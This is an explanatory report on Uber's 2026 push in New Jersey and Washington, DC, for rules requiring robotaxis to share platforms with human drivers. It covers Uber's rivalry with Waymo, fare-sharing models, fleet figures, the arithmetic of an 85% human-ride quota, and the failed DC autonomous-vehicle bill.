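# Uber's lobbying for a rule that robotaxis share a platform with human drivers

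## Robotaxis, ride-hailing apps and the companies in the dispute

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Riders order one on their phones, and several American cities now have hundreds of them on the street. Most ride-hailing trips still have a human driver. The 2026 law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that two apps, Uber and Lyft, split those trips between them in most US cities. Both are ride-hailing platforms, which match riders with cars, set or pass on the fare, and take a share of it.

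In 2026 Uber asked lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, DC, to require every robotaxi service to run on a platform that also uses human drivers, which Uber calls a "hybrid network". Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, opposes the requirement. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in most of its cities it sells rides through its own app, which has no human drivers. In Washington, such a company would have to either put its cars on an app like Uber's or hire drivers to work alongside them, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Lobbying to Put Human Drivers in D.C. Waymos*.

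### What Level 4 means

Vehicle engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself for stretches, but a person must take over when it signals. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set areas and conditions without needing a person to take over. If it meets something it can't handle, it must come to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 would drop the limits on place and conditions.

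Robotaxis are Level 4 cars, which drive themselves only within set limits. On December 2, 2026, Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, announced driverless rides in Las Vegas through Uber's app. According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, the cars serve only the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip and certain shopping and entertainment areas, so anyone going elsewhere in the city needs a different car.

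Motional had been carrying Uber's Las Vegas customers since March, but with a safety driver, a person who sits in a self-driving car under test, ready to take control. Robotaxi companies commonly start this way in a new city. A car with a safety driver still costs its operator a wage and provides much less evidence about the software, so the distinction matters when reading fleet figures. Driverless cars also need staff. Motional employees in Las Vegas answer riders who call for help from the car or the app, and people still have to charge, clean and repair the vehicles.

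Federal regulators, chiefly the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, oversee vehicle safety standards, defects and recalls, and federal law can override state law on the same matter. States decide whether robotaxis may carry passengers and on what terms, including permits and insurance. Cities manage streets, curbs and taxis as far as their state allows. Washington, DC, legislates at both the state and city levels.

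### One fare under each arrangement

The San Francisco Standard's *Why Waymo won't kill Uber* (2025) compared simultaneous prices for one San Francisco commuter's trip from Hayes Valley to the Presidio in March 2025. Waymo charged $14.40. UberX, Uber's standard service, would have cost $11.59, and Uber Comfort Electric, which uses cars similar to Waymo's Jaguars, would have cost $15.96.

The commuter took the Waymo through an own-app service, in which the operator sells rides directly to riders. Waymo found the customer, set the price, sent one of its own cars and kept the whole $14.40, since no platform took a cut. That fare had to cover the car, electricity, cleaning, remote staff and years of software development.

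If he had chosen UberX, Uber would have found him a driver and set the price, and the driver would have supplied the car and paid for fuel. In Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026), Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says he is comfortable keeping the company's take at 20% of bookings. At that rate, Uber would keep about $2.32 of the $11.59 and the driver would get $9.27, though the split on any one trip can differ widely from the average.

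Uber offers Waymo robotaxis through its app in Austin, Texas, and in Atlanta. In Austin, the rider orders an UberX or a Comfort as usual and may get a Waymo. According to Engadget's *Waymo and Uber's Austin robotaxi expansion begins today*, published at the launch, the upfront price is the same either way, and a setting in the app raises the odds of a driverless car. The rider unlocks the car with the Uber app and sees no prompt to tip. In Atlanta, a rider who is matched with a Waymo can refuse it and take a human driver instead. According to Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city*, Waymo supplies the driving technology, monitors the cars and helps riders, while Uber handles charging, cleaning and maintenance. In Austin, a contractor called Avomo does much of that depot work.

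Uber and Waymo do not disclose how they split the fare. When an analyst asked about Waymo on Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi declined to discuss the terms, but he described three models that Uber expected to use with robotaxi companies in general. In the merchant model, Uber pays the partner a fixed sum per trip or per day and bears the risk. If it promised $9 a trip, it would keep $2.59 of an $11.59 fare and lose money on any fare below $9. In the agency model, each side takes a percentage, as Uber and its drivers do now, so both earn more in a good market and less in a bad one. In the third model, Uber or a financing partner buys the cars and pays the software company a monthly or per-mile license fee.

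| Arrangement | Finds the rider and sets the price | Owns the car | Keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-app robotaxi | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Human driver on Uber | Uber | Usually the driver | The driver, less Uber's share |
| Robotaxi on Uber, merchant model | Uber | The robotaxi company | The robotaxi company gets a fixed sum; Uber gains or loses the difference |
| Robotaxi on Uber, agency model | Uber | The robotaxi company | The robotaxi company, less Uber's share |
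| Robotaxi on Uber, licensed software | Uber | Uber or a financier | The car's owner and Uber, less the license fee |

Uber earns nothing from a ride booked through a robotaxi company's own app, but has a stake in every other kind. A robotaxi company that uses Uber gives up some of each fare in return for riders. Uber had 215 million monthly users across rides and delivery in the third quarter of 2026, and Khosrowshahi told investors in 2025 that the average Waymo in Austin and Atlanta completed more trips a day than 99% of Uber's drivers. That comparison makes the platform look somewhat better than it is, because many drivers work only part of a day, while a robotaxi can also work most of the night.

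### From building cars to buying them

Uber once planned to own self-driving technology. In 2016 its co-founder and then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, warned that if somebody else offered a cheaper or better network first, "then Uber is no longer a thing". The company had set up a self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015 by recruiting leading robotics experts. In 2019 the unit raised $1 billion from SoftBank, Toyota and Denso, according to S&P Global's *Mapping Uber's robotaxi technology advancements* (2026).

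By then Uber's self-driving unit was already in trouble. Waymo had sued, alleging that Kalanick conspired with a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, to steal its trade secrets, and Uber settled mid-trial in 2018 for $245 million. In March of that year, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. ABC News' *Uber to dispatch Waymo's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta next year* recounts both episodes. The car's safety driver pleaded guilty in 2023 and received probation. In December 2020, after heavy losses, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora, ending up with a 26% stake.

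Since then Uber has looked for partners, and by April 2026 it had agreements with more than 25 companies in freight, delivery and robotaxis. It has said it will put more than $10 billion into robotaxi partnerships over several years. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said the money is for equity stakes in software companies and for fleet support, meaning depots, operations and purchase commitments to carmakers. In April the Financial Times had estimated over $2.5 billion for stakes and over $7.5 billion for fleets, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026).

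Much of this is still only planned. The agreements depend on partners reaching deployment milestones, and the roughly 120,000 vehicles Uber has committed to are due over the next few years. According to Smart Cities Dive, they include up to 20,000 from Lucid and 10,000 from Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more Rivians. Rivian's robotaxis will not enter service until 2028. The plan still changes Uber's business, which grew by matching riders with cars that other people had paid for. Uber now expects to buy fleets itself, at least until banks and private equity firms are willing to finance them.

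### How large the two fleets are

Waymo operates far more robotaxis than Uber has on its platform. In early December 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week. In its November results, Uber (2026) expected to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 in 2027.

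Some of the 700 driverless cars on Uber's platform may well be Waymo's. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September, according to which Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 300 in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta. Riders in Austin and Atlanta can book Waymo's cars only through Uber. If Uber's total includes those cars, most of the driverless cars on its platform belong to its main robotaxi competitor, while Waymo has committed only about an eighth of its fleet to Uber.

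Uber, however, leads Waymo in customers and profits. It arranged 4.1 billion rides and deliveries in the third quarter, over 300 million a week, and earned $1.4 billion from operations. In August, Khosrowshahi put autonomous vehicles at less than 0.5% of Uber's trips. Alphabet reports Waymo within a segment called Other Bets, which had quarterly revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, according to Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026). In August 2025, Uber's finance chief at the time told investors that its robotaxis were not yet profitable either. Stephanie Brinley, an automotive analyst, told Observer that operators still have to prove that running a robotaxi fleet costs less than paying drivers.

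Both companies are counting on growth in a market that is still very small. S&P Global expects yearly sales of Level 4 vehicles for robotaxi services to rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035.

### Partners and rivals

In 2023, five years after settling their court case, Uber and Waymo began a pilot in Phoenix, Arizona, that put Waymo's cars on Uber's apps for rides and food delivery. They expanded to Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta that June, and in both cities riders can order a Waymo only through Uber. Waymo wanted Uber's reach. "In the early days, we would partner because we didn't have the scale," its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in an interview quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

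The Phoenix arrangement ended in the spring of 2026. It had never involved more than a dozen or so cars, which Waymo took back into its own fleet there, according to CNA's *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*. Uber said the contract had run its course. In July, news broke that Waymo had given notice of a larger change. It would sell rides in Austin and Atlanta through its own app from January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the day of the news.

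Press reports said relations between Waymo and Uber had soured. Waymo complained about how Uber cleaned and routed its cars, and blamed Uber's routing technology after dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta in May. Uber complained that the cars suddenly dropped out of service in bad weather and that the financial terms were unsustainable. It also raised safety problems, including Waymos driving past stopped school buses in Austin.

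Mawakana gave a different reason in November. She said customers wanted a consistent experience and that ordering a Waymo through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot", because a rider with no Waymo nearby got a human driver. Uber says it offered to add a dedicated robotaxi option to its app and that Waymo declined. Uber wants lawmakers to require a shared pool of robotaxis and human drivers, which Waymo gives as its reason for selling rides itself.

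As of early December 2026, Uber and Waymo remain partners in Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" in August, adding that Uber did not want to depend on any single partner. Uber says the coming Waymo app will run "alongside" the existing service, and that hundreds of Waymos will stay on Uber's platform until at least May 2028, when the present contract expires. Neither company has said what happens after that. The end of exclusivity will also let Uber bring other robotaxi companies into both cities, its spokesperson said in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. In Las Vegas the two companies already compete for riders, Waymo through its own app and Uber with cars from Motional and Amazon-owned Zoox.

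## What Uber proposed in New Jersey and Washington, DC

In 2026, Uber proposed rules in New Jersey and Washington, DC that would outlaw services like Waymo's in Las Vegas, which has its own app and no human drivers. In New Jersey, one of Uber's lobbyists circulated draft wording for a law. In Washington, its head of US policy asked the city council in person. Uber calls what it wanted in both places a "hybrid network", but the New Jersey draft was much stricter. Neither proposal became law.

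### The New Jersey draft

WIRED's Aarian Marshall obtained the New Jersey documents and reported on them in July 2026. According to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), the draft would require people to drive at least 85% of a platform's trips for three years wherever the platform sold driverless rides. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) gives the same figures, also from WIRED.

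A lobbyist suggested the wording, and a legislator would have had to adopt it. As of mid-July, it was not in New Jersey's pending robotaxi bill, S1677, which deals with sensors, testing and state approval. There may have been more than one version, since The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* attributes the 85% figure to "one draft".

These accounts leave out details that would determine how hard the rule was to meet, including the period over which a platform would have to reach 85%. If the state checked every hour, a platform would have to hold back robotaxis late at night whenever few people were driving, but if it checked once a year, busy weekdays could make up for quiet nights.

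It is also unclear when the three years would begin. A robotaxi company could wait them out if they began when the law took effect, but not if they began with each platform's first driverless ride. S1677 would set up a three-year pilot program, according to Electrek, so Uber's lobbyist may have meant the quota to last as long as the pilot.

### The request in Washington

Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's US policy team, told a DC Council roundtable in May that the law should require that consumers be able "to take an Uber that's driven by a human", The Next Web reports. Uber was opposing a bill that would let robotaxis operate in the city without a safety driver, arguing that it would give Waymo a monopoly and put drivers out of work.

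According to the transport newsletter Ride AI, Uber instead wanted any law on driverless cars to require a network on which robotaxis and human drivers share an app and riders can choose either. Uber and Waymo testified at the council's hearing on July 13, where 81 witnesses appeared on 17 panels, according to WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026).

Reports of the DC request don't include a minimum share of human rides or an end date. That makes the proposed rule looser than the New Jersey draft and potentially longer-lasting. A company with 200 robotaxis and a few dozen drivers might have complied, unless the council had later set a minimum number of drivers.

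The council did not take up the idea. Greg Rogers of the Innovation Majority Institute, a think tank, reviewed the bill's revised text in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). The changes he lists include fleet caps and bargaining rights for drivers, but no hybrid-network rule. Rogers had publicly called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to serve a company instead of the public, so he would have had good reason to mention such a rule. A council committee voted down the whole bill on November 12, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026).

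Uber had set out its general position in May in the policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (Uber, 2026). According to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026), the company accepts in the paper that robotaxis will displace some drivers, and favors a long transition in which drivers and robotaxis share the platform "for many years". Exame adds that Uber recommends city tolls, management of curb space and strict standards for how fully robotaxi companies use their fleets. A fleet-use standard would be a separate burden on robotaxi companies and could apply without a hybrid-network rule.

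### A shared platform, a quota and a choice of driver

"Hybrid network" can describe how a service works, as it does in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026). Uber already runs platforms that mix robotaxis and human drivers in several cities, though no law requires it. Its proposals would have made this mix compulsory for everyone, and press reports tend to conflate three different ways of doing that.

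| Idea | What the operator must do | Direct limit on driverless rides | Where Uber proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | Run robotaxis on a platform that also has human drivers | None | Washington, DC, and in effect New Jersey |
| Human-driver quota | Have human drivers provide 85% of the platform's rides | 15% of the platform's rides | New Jersey |
| Rider's choice | Let any rider ask for a human driver | None | Washington, DC |

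A shared-platform rule would stop Waymo from selling rides through a robotaxi-only app, but it would not limit how many robotaxis Waymo could run. Over time, a platform could replace most of its drivers with robotaxis and still comply with the rule. The quota would prevent that for three years.

The effect of a right to choose a human driver, which sounds like the mildest of the three ideas, would depend on details that nobody has reported. If the law set no limit on waiting time or price, a platform could offer a driver 40 minutes away at twice the fare. A strict limit on waiting time would require the platform to keep many drivers working across the city, which could cost it more than a small quota.

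Uber already gives riders part of this choice. The company told The Straits Times that riders in Las Vegas can always refuse a robotaxi and take a human driver. They can't yet insist on a robotaxi, though Uber plans a dedicated option "as availability and reliability improve". Ride AI describes the DC request as a right for riders to choose either. If that became law, Uber might have to change its own app too.

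None of the three ideas would put a human driver in a robotaxi. The drivers would be in their own cars, taking other riders. Sheera (2026), in *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, incorrectly wrote that hybrid networks "would require human drivers to be seated in robotaxis". The headline in The Rideshare Guy about putting human drivers "in D.C. Waymos" could lead readers to the same mistake, though the article describes the proposal correctly.

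DC's existing law may have added to the confusion. It requires a safety operator in a self-driving car, and Uber opposed the bill that would have lifted that requirement. The bill died, so Waymo's test cars in Washington will still have safety operators, but because of the existing law rather than Uber's proposal.

A House bill, H.R. 4661, would override state laws that require drivers in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). The bill might well override a state law that put a person in every robotaxi, but it might not affect a law that required robotaxis to share a platform with human drivers, because the robotaxis could still run without a driver inside.

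### What an 85% quota would allow

The quota sets a fixed ratio between the two kinds of ride. Let H be the number of human-driven rides on a platform over some period and D the number of driverless ones. The rule requires H to be at least 85% of the total:

H ≥ 0.85 × (H + D)

Solving for D gives the most driverless rides the platform may provide:

D ≤ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × H ≈ 0.176 × H

Under the draft, a platform would have to provide about 5.67 human-driven rides for every driverless one. A robotaxi-only app could not legally provide any rides, which is why eWeek says the draft could block standalone services.

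The DC bill would have let each company start with up to 200 cars, a realistic size for a first fleet in a new city. Nobody proposed combining that cap with New Jersey's quota, but if they applied together and each car provided 20 rides a day, the fleet would provide 4,000 rides, and the platform would need about 22,700 human-driven rides a day to meet the quota.

Twenty rides per car a day is an assumption, but Waymo's own figures support it. Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week. The Business Times' *Uber’s robotaxi ambition to face scrutiny as shares languish* reported in August that Waymo had about 3,000 cars, which works out to about 24 rides per car per day. With the 4,000 cars Waymo had by December, the average is about 18. Both averages cover the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair.

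| Fleet | Rides per car per day | Driverless rides per day | Human rides needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cars | 18 | 3,600 | 20,400 |
| 200 cars | 20 | 4,000 | 22,700 |
| 200 cars | 24 | 4,800 | 27,200 |
| 800 cars | 20 | 16,000 | 90,700 |

The last row uses the citywide limit of 800 robotaxis in the November version of the DC bill. If all 800 worked on one mixed platform, its human drivers would have to provide about 90,700 rides a day.

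The same ratio would hardly constrain Uber at first. By Khosrowshahi's August figure, fewer than five of every 1,000 Uber trips are driverless. The other 995 would allow Uber about 176 driverless trips, so it could increase its driverless trips about 35-fold, without adding any human-driven ones, before reaching the limit.

That calculation slightly favors Uber because its trips include deliveries. The Tribune's *Uber building infrastructure to commercialise autonomous mobility at global scale* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 3.867 billion trips for the second quarter. If half of those were deliveries, and robotaxis carried only passengers, the driverless share of rides could be almost 1%. Uber would still have room for about 17 times as many driverless rides.

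The New Jersey proposal would count only rides in the state, where Uber would start with no robotaxi rides. None of the 15 places on Uber's list of current and planned robotaxi services for 2026 is in New Jersey. Uber could launch there, expand for three years and quite possibly never come near 15%.

In a smaller market with many robotaxis, the quota could restrict Uber too. Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin in September, all working through Uber's app. At 20 rides a day each, they would provide at least 6,000 rides a day, and the quota would require at least 34,000 human-driven rides to match. If New Jersey measured the share city by city, Uber might have to limit robotaxis in some towns even though it could add many more in others.

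DC's fleet cap would have given every operator the same limit of 200 cars, whereas under New Jersey's draft quota, the number of driverless rides a platform could sell would depend on how many human-driven rides it already had.

The quota would also allow drivers to lose some of their work. If a platform with no robotaxis added them up to the limit and attracted no extra riders, its drivers would lose 15% of their rides without the platform breaking the law.

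### The choices for a company with its own app

A company like Waymo could respond to a hybrid-network rule in three ways. The simplest would be to put its cars on a platform that already has human drivers, as Waymo does with Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Lyft or any other mixed platform would also satisfy the rule, so The Next Web overstates the proposal when it writes that Uber wants to force robotaxis "onto its app". But two apps divide most of the US market, so a robotaxi company would have few platforms to choose from. It would give up part of each fare, and it would have to negotiate that part without the legal option of selling rides on its own.

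Under the New Jersey draft, robotaxi companies on the same platform would also have to share the 15% limit. If Waymo, Motional and Zoox all joined Uber in the state, their combined rides would count toward it. Once they reached the limit, one company could add rides only if another lost some or Uber's human drivers gave more. Uber assigns the rides, so it would have a lot of influence over which companies got them.

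The company could instead recruit drivers for its own app. That might have been fairly cheap in DC, because the reported request set no minimum and a contract with a local taxi firm might have been enough.

To support 200 robotaxis in New Jersey, the company would need drivers for about 22,700 rides a day. If each driver provided ten, which is a guess, some 2,270 people would have to drive every day, or more than 11 for each robotaxi. The draft counts completed rides, so the company would also need customers for all those rides. It would have to build an ordinary ride-hailing business nearly six times the size of its robotaxi business, in competition with Uber and Lyft, before the robotaxis could work at full capacity.

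Waymo could also stay out of both markets. In New Jersey, it might have to wait three years, during which companies that used Uber's platform could start service and win customers. In Washington, the proposed rule had no reported end date. Waymo told the council it had already committed tens of millions of dollars to service centers and charging sites in two of the city's wards. According to Ride AI, it had also driven more than 300,000 autonomous miles there.

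Uber told WIRED that its position is not aimed at any particular company and that it won't apologize for defending a hybrid future, which it calls more efficient and better for drivers. The reported wording would apply to every company, including Tesla, whose robotaxi service, like Waymo's, has no human drivers. But under the New Jersey draft, Tesla and Waymo would start with an allowance of zero, while Uber would start with one far larger than it could soon use. Waymo says it doesn't object to mixed networks, only to a law that requires one kind of network.

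### Other states

The Next Web reports that Uber will propose the hybrid model in other states as they write their laws on driverless cars. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* also describes Uber as pushing for laws that require hybrid networks, without naming a third place where it has done so. eWeek presents the dispute as one over federal rules, but the only two proposals it describes are those in New Jersey and DC.

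Sheera writes that Uber is working with unions in "two US states", Washington and New Jersey. "Washington" almost certainly means Washington, DC, which is not a state. The error could mislead readers because a robotaxi bill failed in Washington State. Axios reports that bills also failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Illinois. It credits union leaders with defeating bills in many states and does not attribute any of these defeats to Uber.

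### Spending on lobbying

Uber and Waymo have both lobbied heavily, but the published sums give little indication of how much either has spent on the hybrid-network rule. In DC, Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026) reports that Waymo stepped up its lobbying at city hall in 2026, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram writes that it "poured money" into the effort, but neither gives a figure. Waymo's tens of millions for service centers may have impressed council members, but that money is a business investment and doesn't count as lobbying. In Congress, Bloomberg Government found self-driving companies increasing their lobbying in February, as lawmakers drafted a highway bill that could help or hinder them.

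New York publishes detailed spending figures. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports preliminary state data for January to June, which appear to show that Uber spent more than nine times as much as Waymo, $10.3 million compared with $1.1 million.

Most of the $10.3 million Uber spent had nothing to do with robotaxis. Uber gave $9.1 million of it to Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group it backs, which campaigned for changes to car insurance law. The group reported spending $12.7 million on lobbying, nearly all of it on advertising and similar costs. Together, Uber and the group spent about $13.8 million, counting the $9.1 million only once.

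The group's political committee also spent $11.97 million supporting Governor Kathy Hochul's primary campaign. New York reports this election spending separately from lobbying. Hochul had proposed the insurance changes, and the legislature passed most of them, including a narrower definition of the serious injuries for which crash victims can sue.

Apart from its payments to the group, Uber spent about $1.2 million in New York, with $219,373 going to lobbyists and $953,903 to other expenses, mostly advertisements. Jefferson does not say how much of that, if any, concerned driverless cars. Waymo spent nearly as much trying to bring robotaxis to the state. It did not succeed, because Hochul dropped her plan to allow them, early in the session.

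## The two bills and what became of them

In both DC and New Jersey, Uber was trying to shape a bill that someone else had written. The DC bill failed in committee on a tied vote in November 2026. The New Jersey bill had cleared its first committees by June, and there is no sign that either house has voted on it since.

### The DC bill as introduced

Charles Allen, who chairs the DC Council's transportation committee, introduced Bill 26-0684 on May 1 with two colleagues, Brooke Pinto and Matthew Frumin. For years, the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) has had the job of creating a permit for driverless testing, but Allen wrote in his cover letter that progress had stalled.

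The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* would have given DDOT 60 days from the law's effective date to offer a driverless testing permit, and 180 days to offer a commercial permit, which would let a company run driverless cars as a business. From January 1, 2028, a company with a commercial permit could have opened an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network", an app that sends out the company's cars to carry passengers or goods for money.

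Under the bill, nobody could have sold robotaxi rides through an app before 2028, although Allen's letter gives the impression that rides could start as soon as DDOT issued commercial permits. Until 2028, a commercial permit might have covered free rides or a fixed shuttle route, but not the service Waymo wanted to sell.

The bill required a company to spend at least 180 days in the city's testing program before applying, and to record at least 250,000 miles in the District during that period. Some accounts mention only the mileage, including the law firm Sidley's analysis, *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). DC has 1,519 miles of public roads, so Sidley calculates that a company would have to cover each mile about 165 times.

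The bill did not specify that those miles had to be driverless, so miles with a safety driver would seem to count. Waymo's 300,000 would then have met the distance requirement.

An applicant would have paid $1 million, which DDOT would have kept even if it refused the permit, and another $5 million on approval. The permit would have lasted three years from the day DDOT issued it, so a company that got one in mid-2027 would have used up about six months of it before it could sell a ride. Renewal would have cost $1.5 million. Sidley compares these fees with the $5,500 in application fees that DC charges a ride-hailing company with human drivers. Each car would also have needed at least $5 million in liability coverage.

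In addition to the fees, companies would have owed a tax of 15 cents on every mile a robotaxi drove, with or without a passenger. The tax would have been 75 cents for a car that drove two miles to a pickup and then three miles with a rider. For a company with 200 cars, the $6 million in permit fees would have equaled the tax on 40 million miles, or about 183 miles per car every day for three years.

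The money would first have covered the cost of running the program. Half of the rest would have gone to public transit, and half to education and job training for ride-hailing drivers who had lost work to robotaxis or were likely to.

Each company could have run up to 200 cars until DDOT approved its plan for parking them, limiting empty miles and serving all parts of the city fairly. DDOT would then have set a higher cap by regulation. Sidley could not tell whether each company would need its own regulation, which could have taken a long time. News reports and Allen's letter describe the 200-car cap as lasting until January 1, 2028, but the bill did not give it an end date.

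### Whether the bill required a hybrid network

The bill as introduced had no hybrid-network rule, so an operator would not have needed any human drivers. It defined an on-demand network as an app through which the permit holder sends out its own cars, which fits a service like Waymo's. An operator would have had to follow the city's existing rules for ride-hailing companies, except those that make sense only for a human driver. It would also have had to make its app usable by people with disabilities and work with the transit agency on possible discounts for rides that connect to trains and buses.

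DDOT could not have added the requirement when it issued permits, either. The bill let it refuse an application only if the company was not in good standing with the testing program, its paperwork was incomplete, or its cars posed an unreasonable risk. The bill defined an unreasonable risk as one greater than that of a human driver of average competence.

When DDOT reviewed a company's network plan, it could set further conditions to ensure "safe, efficient, and lawful operation", which gave Uber one possible opening. Uber might have argued that a mixed platform is more efficient, as it already says of its own model. But a condition that ruled out Waymo's entire business model would have required a very broad reading of "efficient", and Waymo would surely have challenged it.

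The November rewrite probably had no such rule either, since Rogers lists none among its changes.

### The July hearing

The council's transportation committee heard about ten hours of testimony on July 13. Allen told the committee that DC's choice would "set precedent for a lot of other cities", according to Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis*.

The bill's supporters wanted to loosen it. Waymo objected mainly to the cap. Its policy manager, Matthew Walsh, said the company did not want a limit that kept it from serving the city properly. Waymo seemed much less troubled by the mileage tax, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*, and Walsh said the company supported Allen's aim of paying to retrain drivers. He told the council that Waymo's local workforce would grow from dozens to hundreds if it could open a service. Chinyere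 Hubbard, head of the DC Chamber of Commerce, asked the council to drop the cap and let fleets grow as companies met safety milestones, WTOP News reports.

Other industry witnesses did object to the tax. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that business and community groups proposed a charge per trip instead. That would have removed most of the incentive to cut empty miles, because the charge would be the same whether a car drove around for an hour between riders or parked.

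Disability advocates also spoke in favor of the bill. Conner Cummings, representing The Arc of Northern Virginia, said that many autistic people would be more comfortable in a car without a stranger at the wheel. A hybrid network could meet that need if it let riders choose a robotaxi, but it might not if it sent whichever car was nearest.

Lyft would also benefit from a hybrid-network rule. Its policy manager, Marissa Tuell, told the council that she expected robotaxis and drivers to coexist, much as bank tellers had survived cash machines. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favored legalizing the cars, does not report that she asked the council to require such networks. If Lyft's prediction is right, a law requiring them would be mostly unnecessary.

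Drivers and unions opposed the bill, chiefly over jobs. Bill Davis, president of a Teamsters local, dismissed its worker protections as "so-called 'guardrails'" in Teamsters Local 639's *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026). He called on the council to reject the bill, but his statement does not endorse a hybrid network or specify what kind of robotaxi law, if any, the local would accept.

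Council member Allen asked Waymo whether its cars track people on the sidewalk, and said residents feared the sensors could see through clothing. Waymo's David Margines said the sensors could not. Allen ended the hearing by promising to spend the summer revising the bill with the people it would affect.

### The November rewrite

Allen's new version was dated Monday, November 9. He released it that Tuesday, and the committee voted that Thursday. The most detailed public account of this version comes from Rogers, who is not neutral. In a newsletter, he thanked Waymo for making possible an event where he was rallying support for robotaxis in DC. His summary agrees with Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* on the citywide cap and the new labor rights.

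| Provision | Bill of May 1 | Rewrite of November 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in DC before applying | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
| Fees for a first permit | $6 million | $15,000, plus $750 per car |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fleet cap | 200 per company, which DDOT could raise | 200 per company and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
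| Revenue for retraining drivers, after running costs | Half | A quarter for three years, then none |
| New right to organize | None | Ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers |

The rewrite would have made it far cheaper to start a service but much harder to expand one. A company with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 in fees instead of $6 million, but it would have had to go back to the council to add a 201st car. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep perhaps a third of the fleet off the road at any time.

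The shorter testing requirement may not have been easier to meet, since the miles now had to be driverless. Waymo's 300,000 miles with safety drivers would no longer have counted, and it could not have started on the new total until DDOT issued driverless testing permits. But if DDOT missed its deadline for deciding on a permit, the company would have received the permit automatically.

The rewrite's most unusual provision would have given the right to organize and bargain collectively to ride-hailing drivers in DC and to contractors who repair robotaxis or look after their charging equipment. Ride-hailing drivers are generally independent contractors, and federal labor law does not give contractors that right. Rogers writes that no other city has tried to pair robotaxis with such a right. The rewrite would also have let the city limit the hours of the remote staff who help the cars and the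 number of cars each of them handled.

Allen also wanted to act early because, he told reporters, DC and other cities had made a mistake when they let Uber and Lyft enter without rules. He said that this time the city could regulate robotaxis on its own terms. He expected them to become common whether or not the council liked the idea.

The rewrite would have given drivers a bargaining right but removed most of the money for retraining. Under the May bill, 7.5 cents of each mile's tax could have gone to training, before running costs. The rewrite would have reduced that to less than 2 cents, and to nothing after three years, when that share would have gone to better transportation for people with disabilities. Lower permit fees would have shrunk the fund further. A council member who wanted direct help for displaced drivers had some reason to prefer the May bill.

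Companies would also have had to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by 2032, or sooner if one entered service elsewhere in the country, and to make such vehicles a fifth of their fleets by 2034.

### The tied vote

On November 12, the committee split 3–3, which was not enough to send the bill to the full council. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* lists Allen, council chair Phil Mendelson and Christina Henderson as voting for it, and Janeese Lewis George, Zachary Parker and Elissa Silverman as voting against. Lewis George had just won the election for mayor.

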